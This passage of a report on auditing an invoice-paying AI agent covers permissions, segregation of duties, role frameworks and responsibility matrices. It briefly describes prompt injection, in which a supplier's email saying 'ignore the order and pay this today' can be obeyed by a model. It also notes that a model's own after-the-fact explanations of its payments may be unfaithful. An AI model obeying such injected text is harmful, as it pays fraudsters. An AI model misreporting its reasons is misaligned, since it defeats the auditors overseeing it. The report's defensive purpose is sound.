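|---|---|---|---|
| Read mailbox | Confidential letters and prices | Not if the contents leak | Suppliers, staff |
| Read purchase orders | Prices and volumes | Not if the contents leak | The company, suppliers |
| Create supplier | Nothing until a payment follows | Yes, before the first payment | The company |
| Edit supplier bank details | Every unpaid invoice from that supplier | Yes, before the next payment | The company, the supplier |
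| Post invoice | The invoice amount | Yes, with a reversing entry | The company |
| Release payment | The balance of the bank account | Often not | The company, the rightful payee |

A grade should account for how often an action can happen as well as its size. The agent's rules allow it to pay up to €5,000 at a time, and 9,200 payments of that size in a month would total €46 million. Only the agent's instructions set this limit, so the total could be higher, up to whatever the account holds or the bank allows.

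It is safer to grade an action by the worst of its three answers than to turn the answers into points and add them up, which tends to hide the actions that matter. "Edit supplier bank details" moves no money by itself and would look fairly safe on an average score, but it can send a supplier's next ten payments to a thief. Koch and Wellbrock's method for choosing processes to automate has the same weakness because it adds up scores. They rate each process from 1 to 5 on nine dimensions, including risk (scored in reverse), and treat a process that totals 38 to 45 as a strong candidate for a pilot. A process with the worst possible risk and full marks on everything else gets 41. They say that the score is meant to start a conversation and isn't precise, and they separately advise against starting with autonomous high-value payments, so they probably wouldn't follow their own formula in such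 a case.

### Fifteen pairs of tools, five of them in conflict

To guard against dangerous combinations of tools, the company can apply segregation of duties, an accounting principle that divides the steps of a sensitive transaction so that no single actor can complete it alone. The usual method is to review pairs of permissions and mark those that no actor should hold together.

Six tools make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. Nine of these pairs include at least one of the two reading tools, which change nothing, so those pairs don't conflict in this sense. The other six pairs are among the four tools that change something. These tools cover three duties: keeping supplier records (create supplier, edit bank details), recording debts (post invoice) and paying them (release payment). Creating a supplier and editing its bank details belong to the same duty, so that pair passes. Each of the other five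 pairs combines two duties.

| Pair | What a single actor could do |
|---|---|
| Create supplier, post invoice | Invent a supplier and record a debt that somebody else then pays |
| Create supplier, release payment | Pay an invented supplier, if the system allows payment without a posted invoice |
| Edit bank details, post invoice | Redirect a real supplier's account and record a false invoice for it |
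| Edit bank details, release payment | Change an account number and send money to it |
| Post invoice, release payment | Record an invoice for goods that nobody ordered and pay it |

The company can withdraw the two supplier-record tools without stopping any assigned work. The four remaining tools form six pairs, and the only pair that still conflicts is posting and payment. One small drawback is that an invoice from a new supplier now has to wait until someone in purchasing creates the record.

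The last conflict is harder to remove, because the company designed the agent to both post and pay small invoices. Koch and Wellbrock sketch a more limited invoice agent, which compares the invoice with the order and the goods receipt, drafts a note about mismatches and prepares a booking or approval proposal. It can't change master data such as bank details or release payments above a threshold. Having a person confirm every booking would remove the conflict. But at one minute each, confirming the 9,200 small invoices would take about 153 hours a month, roughly one full-time job, and the company bought the agent to save that time. The company can reasonably keep the conflict if someone with the authority to do so accepts it in writing and other controls, such as an approval threshold that the payment system enforces, limit the damage.

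The traditional list of conflicts also omits a danger that is much greater with agents than with clerks. A clerk who reads an email from a stranger saying "ignore the order and pay this today" will usually recognise the request as odd. A language model receives both the email and its own instructions as text, and may follow the email as if it were part of those instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. "Read mailbox" is therefore dangerous when combined with any tool that changes something. This adds four conflicting pairs to the original five. Two of the four, reading mail with posting and reading mail with payment, remain after the company withdraws the supplier tools.

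### Whether two agents on the same model count as two people

An organisation could address the remaining conflict by having one agent read the mail and post invoices, and another release payments. Does this restore segregation of duties if both agents run on the same language model?

Splitting posting and payment release between two agents restores part of the separation of duties. If each agent has its own login, and neither login permits the other agent's job, a posting agent that goes wrong can't release a payment. An attacker who steals one agent's credentials gets only half the access they need. This holds whichever model the agents use, but only if the logins are really separate, because the accounting system treats two agents that share a service account as one user.

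Segregation between people also gives the company a second judgement, which is less useful when both agents share a model. Suppose that each agent, checking alone, misses 1 in 100 forged invoices. If their mistakes were independent, 1 in 10,000 would get past both. If the second agent missed half of the invoices that the first had missed, 1 in 200 would get through. If it missed all of them, the rate would stay at 1 in 100. For two copies of one model with similar instructions and the same email, the rate seems likely to be closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000, because the second copy sees whatever misled the first.

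The company can measure how often its two agents fail together by giving both the same batch of forged invoices. The batch has to be large, because if the first agent fails on 1 forgery in 100, a batch of 1,000 would produce only about ten cases for checking whether the second agent fails too.

The organisation can also make the agents less alike, probably most usefully by giving them different information. If the paying agent sees only the order, the goods receipt and the posted amount, a manipulative email never reaches it directly, although the posting agent could still pass on a sentence from the email in a comment field. Using a different model for the second agent may also help. The buyer has to check which model it uses, because nearly all of the products in the *2025 AI Agent Index* rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and another vendor's agent may run on the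 same one. For simple conditions, such as whether the amount matches the order, a fixed rule in the payment system would be better than either agent, because emails can't influence it.

People can undo the split too. If one engineer can edit both agents' instructions and reset both logins, that engineer can have a false invoice posted and paid without anyone's help. Deterrence is also weaker than with clerks, who know a colleague may report them and they could lose their jobs. Splitting the work is still worthwhile because it limits what one faulty or hijacked agent can do. But the company shouldn't count the second agent as an independent reviewer until it has tested how often the two fail together.

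### How the listing goes wrong

A company that follows this procedure can still produce a register that misleads its auditor, often because it records nominal rights, which appear in the design, instead of effective rights, which the agent can actually use. Suppose the engineer withdraws the two supplier tools by deleting their descriptions from the text that the model receives. The register now lists four tools and one conflict. But if the surrounding program would still carry out a call to "edit supplier bank details", and the service account still has the right, the agent can make the change whenever the model produces that call. An auditor can check this by sending the call from a test copy of the agent and seeing whether the accounting system refuses it.

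Leaving an agent off the list makes the analysis of the others unreliable. For example, the purchasing software's assistant can create suppliers, and the invoice agent can post and pay invoices. Each looks acceptable by itself, but together they can take an invented supplier from first email to payment without any person seeing it, and a fraudster may be able to write to both. Nobody would have designed or tested this division of duties between the two agents. After each agent has passed its own check, pairs of permissions therefore need checking across every agent and script in the whole process.

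Access granted for a trial is often the hardest to notice, because nothing breaks when it stays. An invoice agent, for example, may have received "edit supplier bank details" in March for a two-week experiment in cleaning up old records, and kept it after the experiment ended. An expiry date on the credential would have forced someone to justify renewing it. For access without an expiry date, the company can list the rights that an agent hasn't used for 90 days and ask the agent's owner whether each is still needed. Some will be, such as a right the agent needs only when the accounts close at the end of the year. The company can withdraw those as well and grant them again in December for as long as the work takes.

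## Describing the agent's role in the work

A register shows what the invoice agent can change, but not what part it plays in getting suppliers paid. No clerk sees the 9,200 small invoices it handles each month. A second company could give its agent the same tools for posting invoices and releasing payments, but have a clerk approve every payment first. The two register entries would look almost identical, yet the auditor would need different tests, because at the second company she would want to know what the clerk looks at before approving.

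The tools for describing an agent's part in the work come from several fields, including information systems, research on people who operate machines, and older AI research on multi-agent systems. Hardly any were designed for auditors.

### The work around the agent on one page

Steven Alter, an information systems researcher at the University of San Francisco, developed the work system method over several decades with the help of business students. A work system consists of people, machines or both, using resources to produce something for customers inside or outside the organisation. In *Applications of AI in sociotechnical work systems*, Alter (2024) gives the method's six steps:

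1. Identify the smallest work system that has the problem.
2. Summarise it as it is now on one page, called a snapshot.
3. Evaluate how it performs, using measurements, key incidents, social relations and other factors.
4. Look more closely where necessary, with any other technique that helps.
5. Propose changes by writing a snapshot of the improved system.
6. Describe the likely improvement and explain why it justifies the effort.

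An internal auditor would mainly use the first four steps, since she shouldn't design a process that she will later audit.

The smallest work system depends on the problem. If the agent keeps posting invoices against the wrong orders, the system might include only the agent, the mailbox, the purchase orders and the clerk. If the worry is that a thief could redirect a payment, the system must also include the purchasing staff who maintain supplier records, because a false account number could enter those records. An auditor who left out the purchasing staff might find nothing wrong with a payment to the thief, since the agent paid the account on record.

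For the payment question, the snapshot might look like this.

| Element | Invoice company |
|---|---|
| Customers | Suppliers, departments that ordered goods, finance director |
| Products and services | Paid invoices, entries in the accounts |
| Activities | Purchasing staff maintain supplier records. Suppliers email invoices. The agent matches and posts them. The agent pays those of €5,000 or less. The clerk checks and pays the rest. |
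| Participants | Suppliers, purchasing staff, clerk, head of accounts payable |
| Information | Invoices, purchase orders, supplier records, account balances |
| Technology | Invoice agent, accounting system, email, bank connection |

The agent appears under technology, not participants, even though it carries out two of the activities. Alter does the same in his own example, an invented hiring system in which one program communicates with applicants and another ranks them. The programs carry out five of the ten activities on his page, but he counts only people as participants. In a fully automated work system, the participants box is empty. The invoice company comes close to that for small invoices, where no employee acts between the supplier's email and the bank.

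A snapshot is quick to write and hard to misunderstand, but it lacks detail. "The agent matches and posts them" doesn't distinguish an invoice with a correct order number from one where the agent had to guess. The snapshot also leaves out volumes, limits and access rights.

### Six roles and eighteen facets of work

Alter's agent responsibility framework is a grid for describing what an organisation delegates to software. *Responsibility Modeling for Operational Contributions of Algorithmic Agents* (Alter, 2022) applies it to two examples. One side of the grid has six roles, ordered by how directly the software takes part in the work. The invoice examples in this table are things an agent could do, and the company's agent doesn't do all of them.

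| Role | Meaning | Example with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches the work without taking part | Reports invoices unpaid after 30 days |
| Providing information | Gives people facts to work with | Shows the clerk the matching order |
| Providing capabilities | Gives people a means of doing something | Lets the clerk compare a supplier's prices over time |
| Controlling activities | Enforces rules or raises alarms | Blocks a second invoice with the same number |
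| Coproducing activities | Does one part while people do another | Drafts an entry that the clerk completes |
| Executing activities | Does the activity itself | Releases a payment |

The other side has the 18 facets of work, or aspects of an activity, listed in Alter (2021), *Facets of Work*. They can be sorted loosely into three groups. Some are mental work: thinking, learning, planning, making decisions, applying knowledge and representing reality. Others involve information or other people: processing and providing information, communicating, coordinating and interacting socially. The rest are physical work, support work, service, creating value, improvising, controlling execution and maintaining security.

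Six roles and 18 facets make 108 combinations, and Alter advises considering only those that matter for the system at hand. For the invoice agent, those might be the following:

| Facet | Agent's role | What this means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Processing information | Executing | It extracts the amount, supplier and order number |
| Making decisions, up to €5,000 | Executing | It decides whether the invoice matches, and pays |
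| Making decisions, above €5,000 | Providing information | It gives the clerk the invoice and the order it found |
| Representing reality | Executing | Its entries become the company's record of what it owes |
| Improvising | Executing | It looks for another order when the number is wrong |
| Coordinating | Controlling | It determines which invoices reach the clerk |
| Maintaining security | None assigned | It is the first to process emails from strangers |

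The agent does some parts of the work itself and only supports people in others. Its role in making decisions changes with the size of the invoice. A process diagram would normally show the matching and the payment but probably not the improvising, where an auditor would expect the least predictable results.

The coordinating row is also easy to overlook. A supplier who splits a €12,000 invoice into three of €4,000 prevents all three from reaching the clerk, even though the agent follows its instructions each time. The security row is empty because nobody thought of reading invoices as security work. An empty cell is fine if somebody else covers that facet, but here nobody does.

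The order of the roles can mislead, because an agent with less direct involvement doesn't always have less influence. At one minute each, the clerk's 800 large invoices take about 13 hours a month. If she uses that minute to compare the invoice with the order the agent picked, and never looks for a better match, the agent has largely made the decision, even though its role is described as "providing information".

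Two auditors could also fill in the grid differently. Alter allows facets to overlap, since making a decision usually involves processing information too, and "control" is both a role and a facet. The grid also has no place for logins or payment limits, so the company still needs the list of permissions.

### Rating each stage of a task separately

Engineers who study how people work with machines have a longer tradition of grading automation. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), it began with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank made for remote-controlled undersea work. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer acts without consulting anyone.

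In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating the level of automation separately for four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at the next. They suggested choosing the level for each stage first by its effects on the person, including workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

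An auditor can fill in the four stages for each kind of invoice.

| Stage | Small invoice, order found | Large invoice, order found | Small invoice, wrong order number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Analyse it | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Decide | Agent | Clerk | Agent, or clerk if the agent passes it on |
| Act | Agent | Clerk | Agent, or clerk if the agent passes it on |

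The last column shows that when the order number is wrong, the agent decides whether to pass the invoice to the clerk. The company may not have meant to delegate that decision. An auditor who checks only how well the clerk handles the invoices she receives will miss every invoice that the agent should have passed on but didn't.

The model fits an agent imperfectly. An agent may repeat its cycle of text and tool calls eight times for one invoice, making a small choice with each call about what to look up next. Labelling all of this "gather information" hides some decisions. Still, the table takes perhaps ten minutes to make, and it shows where a person is supposed to step in.

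### Levels and profiles for AI agents

More recent scales often give a whole agent one level. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base theirs on what the user does:

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over |
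| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they describe how one agent would work at each of the five levels, with the same model, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency.

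The scale works best when a person gives an assistant a task. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services. For the invoice agent, that is arguably the supplier whose email triggers it. The company doesn't want suppliers to approve payments, so an auditor would have to replace "user" with a named employee, such as the clerk.

Even then, two agents at the same level can carry different risks. Suppose a company has two agents that both stop for approval in certain cases, which puts them at level 4. Agent A asks a clerk to approve every payment but changes suppliers' bank details without asking. Agent B asks before changing bank details but pays small invoices without asking. The greatest danger with agent A is that someone tricks it into changing an account number and the clerk then approves payment of a genuine invoice to the wrong account,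 because her screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount. The greatest danger with agent B is that it pays a false invoice that matches a real order. An auditor who knew only that both agents were at level 4 might plan the same tests for both, and would probably miss one of the two problems.

Feng and colleagues see a similar weakness in safety rules that look only at whether an agent can finish a task alone. A level 5 agent that can earn money without help carries much the same risk in practice as a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep users from approving requests without reading them.

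*Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study, describes agents that could send email, run commands on a computer and manage files, but appeared to be only at level 2 on Mirsky's scale from 0 to 5. The researchers put them below level 3 because the agents couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it over. The low level in this case reflects a missing safeguard, but a manager who saw only "level 2 of 5" might think the agents were fairly harmless.

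Level numbers aren't comparable between scales either. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes one scale on which people and AI collaborate as equals at level 3, and another, matching Feng and colleagues', on which the agent leads and the user advises at that level. On Mirsky's scale, level 3 requires an agent to know its limits. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines the autonomy level as the most complex task an agent can complete at a given success rate. That measures skill, whereas Feng and colleagues' levels describe a design. A vendor who advertises a "level 3 agent" without naming the scale therefore tells the buyer very little.

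Some proposals use more than one number. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates an agent's capability and its permitted autonomy on separate scales, and the first rating informs the second without determining it. An organisation could therefore keep a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy. This resembles the division between possible and permitted actions, but it applies to the whole agent. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) starts from four dimensions of authority but combines them into five overall levels, which brings back much of the problem with using a single number.

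In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose profiling agents on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the ability to affect the surroundings. Goal complexity ranges from a single direct aim to goals the agent sets for itself. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) summarises generality as a range from specialised agents to ones that can move between fields.

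The profile shows well how access changes an agent. Removing the invoice agent's access to "release payment" would lower its efficacy without changing its model or instructions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise argue that an underlying model's profile may vary greatly with its tools and surroundings.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score is harder to apply to office work. It depends on how much an agent can change and on whether it acts in a simulated environment, a physical one, or a "mediated" one, where people carry out its suggestions. A payment system fits none of these categories, because the money is real and nobody has to carry out the suggestion. An agent with limited impact scores 2 out of 5 if the assessor treats the system as mediated, and 3 if the assessor treats it as physical. For intermediate impact, the scores are 3 and 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores as heuristics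 that need refinement for particular sectors, so an auditor would probably do better to write down the largest payment the agent can make.

### The invoice agent as a Gaia role

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs work together, needed precise role descriptions long before language models could use tools. The Gaia method, which Michael Wooldridge, Nicholas Jennings and David Kinny published in 2000, describes a role by its responsibilities, permissions, activities (work it does alone) and protocols (its exchanges with other roles). Responsibilities are either liveness responsibilities, which describe what the role must get done, or safety responsibilities, which describe conditions that must always hold.

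The invoice agent's role might look like this.

| Part of the role | Invoice processor |
|---|---|
| Description | Matches supplier invoices to orders, posts them and pays small ones |
| Protocols | ReceiveInvoice (from a supplier), PassToClerk |
| Activities | MatchOrder, PostInvoice, ReleasePayment |
| Permissions | Read the invoice mailbox, purchase orders and supplier records; create accounting entries; create payments of €5,000 or less |
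| Liveness | (ReceiveInvoice . MatchOrder . (PassToClerk \| (PostInvoice . (ReleasePayment \| PassToClerk))))^ω |
| Safety | Every payment is €5,000 or less, belongs to one posted invoice and goes to the account that purchasing approved. No invoice is paid twice. |

In the liveness line, a full stop means "followed by", a vertical bar means "or", and ω means the whole sequence repeats forever. The agent receives an invoice and looks for its order. If it finds none, it passes the invoice to the clerk. Otherwise it posts the invoice, then either pays it or passes it on for payment.

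An auditor can turn this description into checks fairly directly. Each safety condition becomes a search of the payment records, for example for two payments with the same invoice number. She can use the liveness line to check for lost work, since every invoice in the mailbox should end in either a payment or a handover. But the line sets no deadline, so an invoice that has waited a year doesn't strictly break it. The company would have to add a deadline.

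The role's permissions don't include creating suppliers or changing bank details. If the service account still has those two tools, that mismatch is an audit finding. It doesn't show in the role description alone, because Gaia records what a role may use but not what a login can access.

The Gaia method also depended on developers building each agent to fit its role. A language model given the whole table in its instructions may still pay an invoice twice. Gaia uses "responsibility" in a different sense, for a property that the agent's behaviour should have, so an employee still has to answer for the work.

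### Moise+ and the question of who must do what

Gaia puts everything about one role in one place. Moise+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier published in 2002, describes the whole organisation in three separate parts:

- The structural part lists roles and groups, who has authority over whom, and which roles one agent may hold together.
- The functional part breaks goals into smaller goals and bundles them into missions, whoever ends up carrying them out.
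- The part on duties (the "deontic" specification) links the other two by stating which role may, or must, take on which mission.

At the invoice company, the structure might include an invoice processor, an approver and a keeper of supplier records, with a rule that nobody may be both processor and record keeper. The missions might be matching and posting invoices, paying small ones, approving large ones, checking that goods arrived, and updating supplier records. The agent, as processor, would have a duty to match and post invoices and pay small ones, while the clerk would have a duty to approve large ones.

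An auditor can then look for a mission that no role is required to take on. At the invoice company, this might be the check on the goods, which a manager gave the agent although it can't access warehouse records. If the company moves the check to a warehouse employee, it changes only one line in the duties.

Separating what an agent may do from what it must do also helps, because an agent can break a rule by doing nothing. An auditor who checked only against a list of permitted actions wouldn't notice an agent leaving difficult invoices unread. Calvanese and colleagues trace the governance of agents to the same research tradition, which regulates behaviour through obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The frame they propose for agents in business processes also includes assigning roles and segregating duties.

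A full Moise+ description would be excessive for one agent and one clerk. It makes more sense when many agents and people share a process and their duties often change.

### Hardly anyone has tested whether these tools help

The work system method has the longest record of use. From 2003 to 2017, business students wrote more than 700 briefings with successive versions of it, often about systems at their own employers. Alter found that the template kept students' attention on the business problem rather than the technology. He also found many of their recommendations "mundane", such as giving more training to people who had received too little, which partly led him to the facets. These are a teacher's impressions of coursework, so they don't show whether the method would help an auditor find more problems with an AI agent.

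The evidence for the agent responsibility framework consists of illustrations. Alter applied the framework to invented cases, such as the hiring system, and Alter (2025) presented its roles and facets again for intelligent agents. He chose the 18 facets "in a largely informal manner" and remarked that other researchers might have been satisfied with three, 15 or 23.

Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure their levels, which they call assisted evaluation. An assessor first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it misses the pass mark, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This could take five rounds, and the result depends on the agent's skill as well as its design, because a weaker agent needs more help. They also propose that an independent body issue a certificate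 stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Giving the agent a new tool could invalidate the certificate. They report no trial results for either idea. The TrustX framework has adopted the five levels for sorting agents by risk, which shows that other people find them usable, but not that the sorting is accurate.

Gaia and Moise+ are supported instead by examples that their inventors worked through in detail. These include a telephone company's process for preparing quotations, described in Gaia, and a football team of robots, described in Moise+. The examples show that the notation can describe such systems, but an auditor needs to know more than that.

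A proper test wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could plant ten faults in a copy of a process like this one, give the tool to half of a group of auditors and only the usual documents to the other half, and count the faults each half finds. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for any of these tools. Until someone does, the best argument for them is that using them raises specific questions a company can check for itself, such as who decides whether the clerk sees an invoice.

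### A member of the organisation or a part of the system

Gaia and Moise+ describe software using terms from human organisations, whereas Alter classifies it as technology. People who write about AI agents in companies disagree over which approach is better.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (2025), published with the consultancy BCG, argues that executives can no longer assume that tools automate tasks and people make decisions. Calvanese and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include people, which fits this view. The view is also practical, because companies already know how to write job descriptions, limit what an employee may sign, and separate duties, and most of this is useful for an agent that can pay invoices. A company that treats the agent as an ordinary tool might skip all of these steps.

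The market research firm IDC (2025) argues the opposite, that the idea of AI joining the workforce as a co-worker "misreads its function". Alter also treats AI as software that a work system uses, and holds that the same concerns apply whether or not the software contains AI. Treating the agent as software makes it harder to blame the agent. A company that lists the agent as a participant may be tempted to name it as accountable for the payment, but the finance director can't get a meaningful explanation from it or impose consequences on it.

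In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) argues against treating AI agents as either neutral tools or a human team. Groups of agents divide work, hand it over and follow routines, so they have some of an organisation's problems. But they lack what keeps people's behaviour steady, such as motivation, trust, employment and moral accountability, and depend instead on prompts, memory, tools and permissions. Liu tested seven ways of organising agents on 8,000 simulated tasks and also examined runs with real language models. Arrangements that imitated human ones often did worse when they added handovers that lost information, or discussions among agents that made the same mistakes. Simulations partly reflect the assumptions built into them, and Liu doesn't offer the results as an estimate for all agent systems. The results also cover only how well the agents work, so they don't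 show how well anyone can audit them.

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, likewise want to borrow from organisation theory, but only what suits machines. They mention that language-model agents don't stay consistently in an assigned role over a long exchange. That weakens the comparison with a job description, since a human employee can usually remember theirs throughout the working day.

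For an auditor, much of the dispute is about why a particular control works. Separate logins restrict both an agent and a clerk, but fear of dismissal restrains only the clerk. Training falls between these two. A clerk will probably remember a manager's correction the next day, but an agent will repeat the mistake unless someone changes its instructions or stores the correction where the model will receive it.

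The company can therefore use the organisational tools that divide access and work, and still list the agent as part of the system when it names who is responsible for the result. Alter's approach is the safer default, mainly because forgetting that software isn't an employee seems a more serious mistake than using a slightly dull word for it.

### Choosing a tool by the question

For a single agent like the one at the invoice company, the snapshot, the table of stages and the Gaia role are probably enough, and two people who know the process could write all three in an afternoon. They do not replace a RACI chart for dividing duties among people, hazard analysis for identifying how harm could arise, or process mining for reconstructing what happened from logs.

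| Question | Tool | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who and what else takes part in this work? | Work system snapshot | Exceptions, volumes and access rights |
| What part does the agent play in each kind of activity? | Agent responsibility framework | Payment limits and logins |
| Where does a person decide, and in which cases? | Ratings for each stage of the task | What the person looks at before deciding |
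| How closely should people supervise each of fifty agents? | Feng and colleagues' five levels | Which actions need approval |
| How does a new tool or setting change the agent? | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile | The size of the possible loss |
| Which rules can the auditor test against the records? | Gaia role | Whether the agent's login allows it to break them |
| Which duties must stay apart, and which has nobody taken on? | Moise+ | Who answers when something goes wrong |

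## Deciding who answers for what the agent does

A role description can forbid paying an invoice twice, but it doesn't settle whom the finance director should ask when an agent does so. Questioning the agent won't tell her much. The company therefore has to decide beforehand which person will explain each of the agent's actions, and check that this person will be able to.

### The company can hand over the work but still has to answer for it

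Economists and lawyers have studied what goes wrong when one person acts for another, and Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies both traditions to AI. In the common law of agency, an agent is a person who consents to act on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. A language model can't give this kind of consent, so the invoice agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. The same problems still arise, because the agent may have information the company lacks, and it has discretion in how it does the work.

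Kolt argues that the familiar remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Any consequences for what the invoice agent does have to fall on a person or on the company.

Some philosophers have argued that harms caused by a learning system may fall into a "responsibility gap", where nobody is to blame, because blame requires control or foresight and nobody can foresee what the system will do in a particular case. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies with the case of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon. The commander could have left it off, and nothing would have happened without the decision to activate it, so the control that blame requires still exists.

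The invoice agent starts whenever an email arrives, so the closest anyone comes to starting it is deciding to put it into service with those six tools. Whoever made that decision could foresee that the agent would misread some invoices, though not which ones. That is reason enough to require them to explain why they accepted the risk, but it doesn't show that they were at fault for a particular payment, since they may have taken every sensible precaution.

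Software developers, who have used agents longer than most accountants, assign responsibility in much the same way. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied the writings of four early adopters from 2025 and then surveyed developers in 2026. Agents had become much more involved in the work by 2026, but humans were still accountable for it. The study is exploratory and not meant to represent developers in general.

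### Agents that give an account themselves

Cranefield and Oren take a minority view. They ask what software would need in order to take part in accountability, both giving accounts and demanding them from others.

In their invented example, a robot on an earthquake relief mission delivers supplies hours late. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial map when it had to change its route. The robot answers that a rule allowed such requests only if its map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour for all the robots. She also postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so they can fly more often. Several drones then fail, and her own supervisor finds that she never consulted a maintenance technician.

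The robot's answer is useful because the operator can look up the rule, which was stored before the delivery. A language model has no such rule to report, and the reasons it gives for a payment may have little to do with what produced the payment, as in the PocketOS case. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls such explanations a "post-hoc mirage". It argues that the only source of truth should be the records that the surrounding infrastructure makes at the time, and that responsibility rests entirely with the people who configure the agent.

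"Entirely" seems too strong for a company where an engineer configures the agent and a manager decides to use the result. The two papers are closer on evidence than they seem, though. Cranefield and Oren also want agents to keep a trace of each task that records the situation at each decision, the options considered and the outcome.

Their view has more difficulty with what happens after the explanation. They list four remedies: putting the error right, compensating the victim, punishing those responsible and preventing a repetition. An agent could help to reverse a wrong posting, and a change to its instructions might prevent the next one, but only the company can compensate a supplier. As for punishment, Cranefield and Oren expect a rational software agent to give priority to goals for which it may face sanctions. That could work for a program designed to maximise an explicit score, but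 there is little reason to expect it from a language model whose instructions only mention a penalty. For now, an agent's explanation is best used as a lead by the person who has to account for what happened.

### A responsibility matrix for six activities

Many companies record such decisions in a RACI matrix, which has a row for each activity and a column for each role. The responsible people (R) do the work. The accountable person (A) makes the final decision, and each activity should have only one accountable person. Others are consulted beforehand (C) or kept informed (I).

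In the matrix below, a person holds the R (responsible) for the two activities that the agent "does". R normally goes to whoever does the work, so a company could assign it to the agent, but responsibility is a duty, which a program can't hold.

| Activity | Agent | Clerk | Head of accounts payable | Head of purchasing | Engineer | Finance director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post an invoice | Does it | R | A | | | |
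| Pay €5,000 or less | Does it | | A, R | | | I |
| Pay more than €5,000 | | R | A | C | | I |
| Change bank details | | I | I | A, R | | |
| Edit the agent's instructions | | C | A | C | R | I |
| Stop the agent | | R | A | I | R | I |

The clerk's R for posting means that she looks each morning for invoices the agent has left in the mailbox, but doesn't repeat the agent's work.

Purchasing and accounts payable each thought the other was in charge of bank details. The row for bank details settles this by giving the responsibility to purchasing, which also means that the department that makes payments doesn't change account numbers. Accounts payable has to be told of each change so that someone can phone the supplier before the next payment.

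Companies may forget the last two rows because they look like IT maintenance. Under this matrix, the engineer writes a new instruction, but the head of accounts payable has to approve it before the agent receives it. Two roles are marked R for stopping the agent, so the company also has to specify what each one does. The clerk could disable the account immediately, without asking anyone, while the engineer looks for payments the agent left half finished.

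*HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) includes a comparable matrix for a system that decides on short-term bank loans, with eight activities and seven roles, including the customer. For an individual loan decision, the business manager is accountable, the customer is consulted, and the HADA software, which runs the decision model, is responsible. No person has the job of seeing that individual decisions are made properly. For creating work tickets, HADA is both responsible and accountable, so if it fails to open a ticket for a customer's complaint, the customer has nobody to hold to account.

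The scripted scenarios that accompany the matrix also show how a single letter in it can matter. In one, a data scientist finds that adding the applicant's postcode reduces credit losses, and the new version goes into use without anyone noticing the ethical problem. A customer later complains. In the matrix, the ethics manager has no part in optimising the model and is only informed (I) when the business manager approves it for use. If that I were a C, for consulted, the ethics manager would have seen the postcode change before it affected any customer.

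The matrix also has no row for stopping the system, although the paper lists the lack of reliable kill switches as a problem. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta ran their scenarios in a test environment and call their allocation of roles illustrative, so their work doesn't show that the matrix helps in practice.

### Whether the named person can do what the matrix expects

The responsibility matrix lists the head of accounts payable as accountable for about 9,200 small payments a month, none of which she sees. It does not show whether she gets a daily report of unusual payments or has the power to halt them.

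*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) defines a responsibility vacuum as a situation in which an irreversible decision has occurred and nobody had both authority and capacity. Someone has authority over a decision if they hold the formal right to trigger it and the organisation recognises them as the decision-maker, whether or not they understand it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what went into the decision, what happened to it and how it might fail.

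If the test applies to each payment, the invoice company has thousands of vacuums a month, because the agent pays within seconds and nobody can reconstruct its reasons that quickly. That makes the definition too blunt to be much help. It works better for decisions that people make. The head of accounts payable could spend weeks considering whether to let the agent pay small invoices, so she could have had both the authority and the capacity to make that decision. The clerk has authority over each large payment, but her capacity depends on what she can learn in about a minute. If she approves whatever has a green tick beside it, she is relying on a stand-in signal instead of understanding the payment, and the review has become what the paper calls a ritual. The company has to test whether her review catches errors, as it would test any other control.

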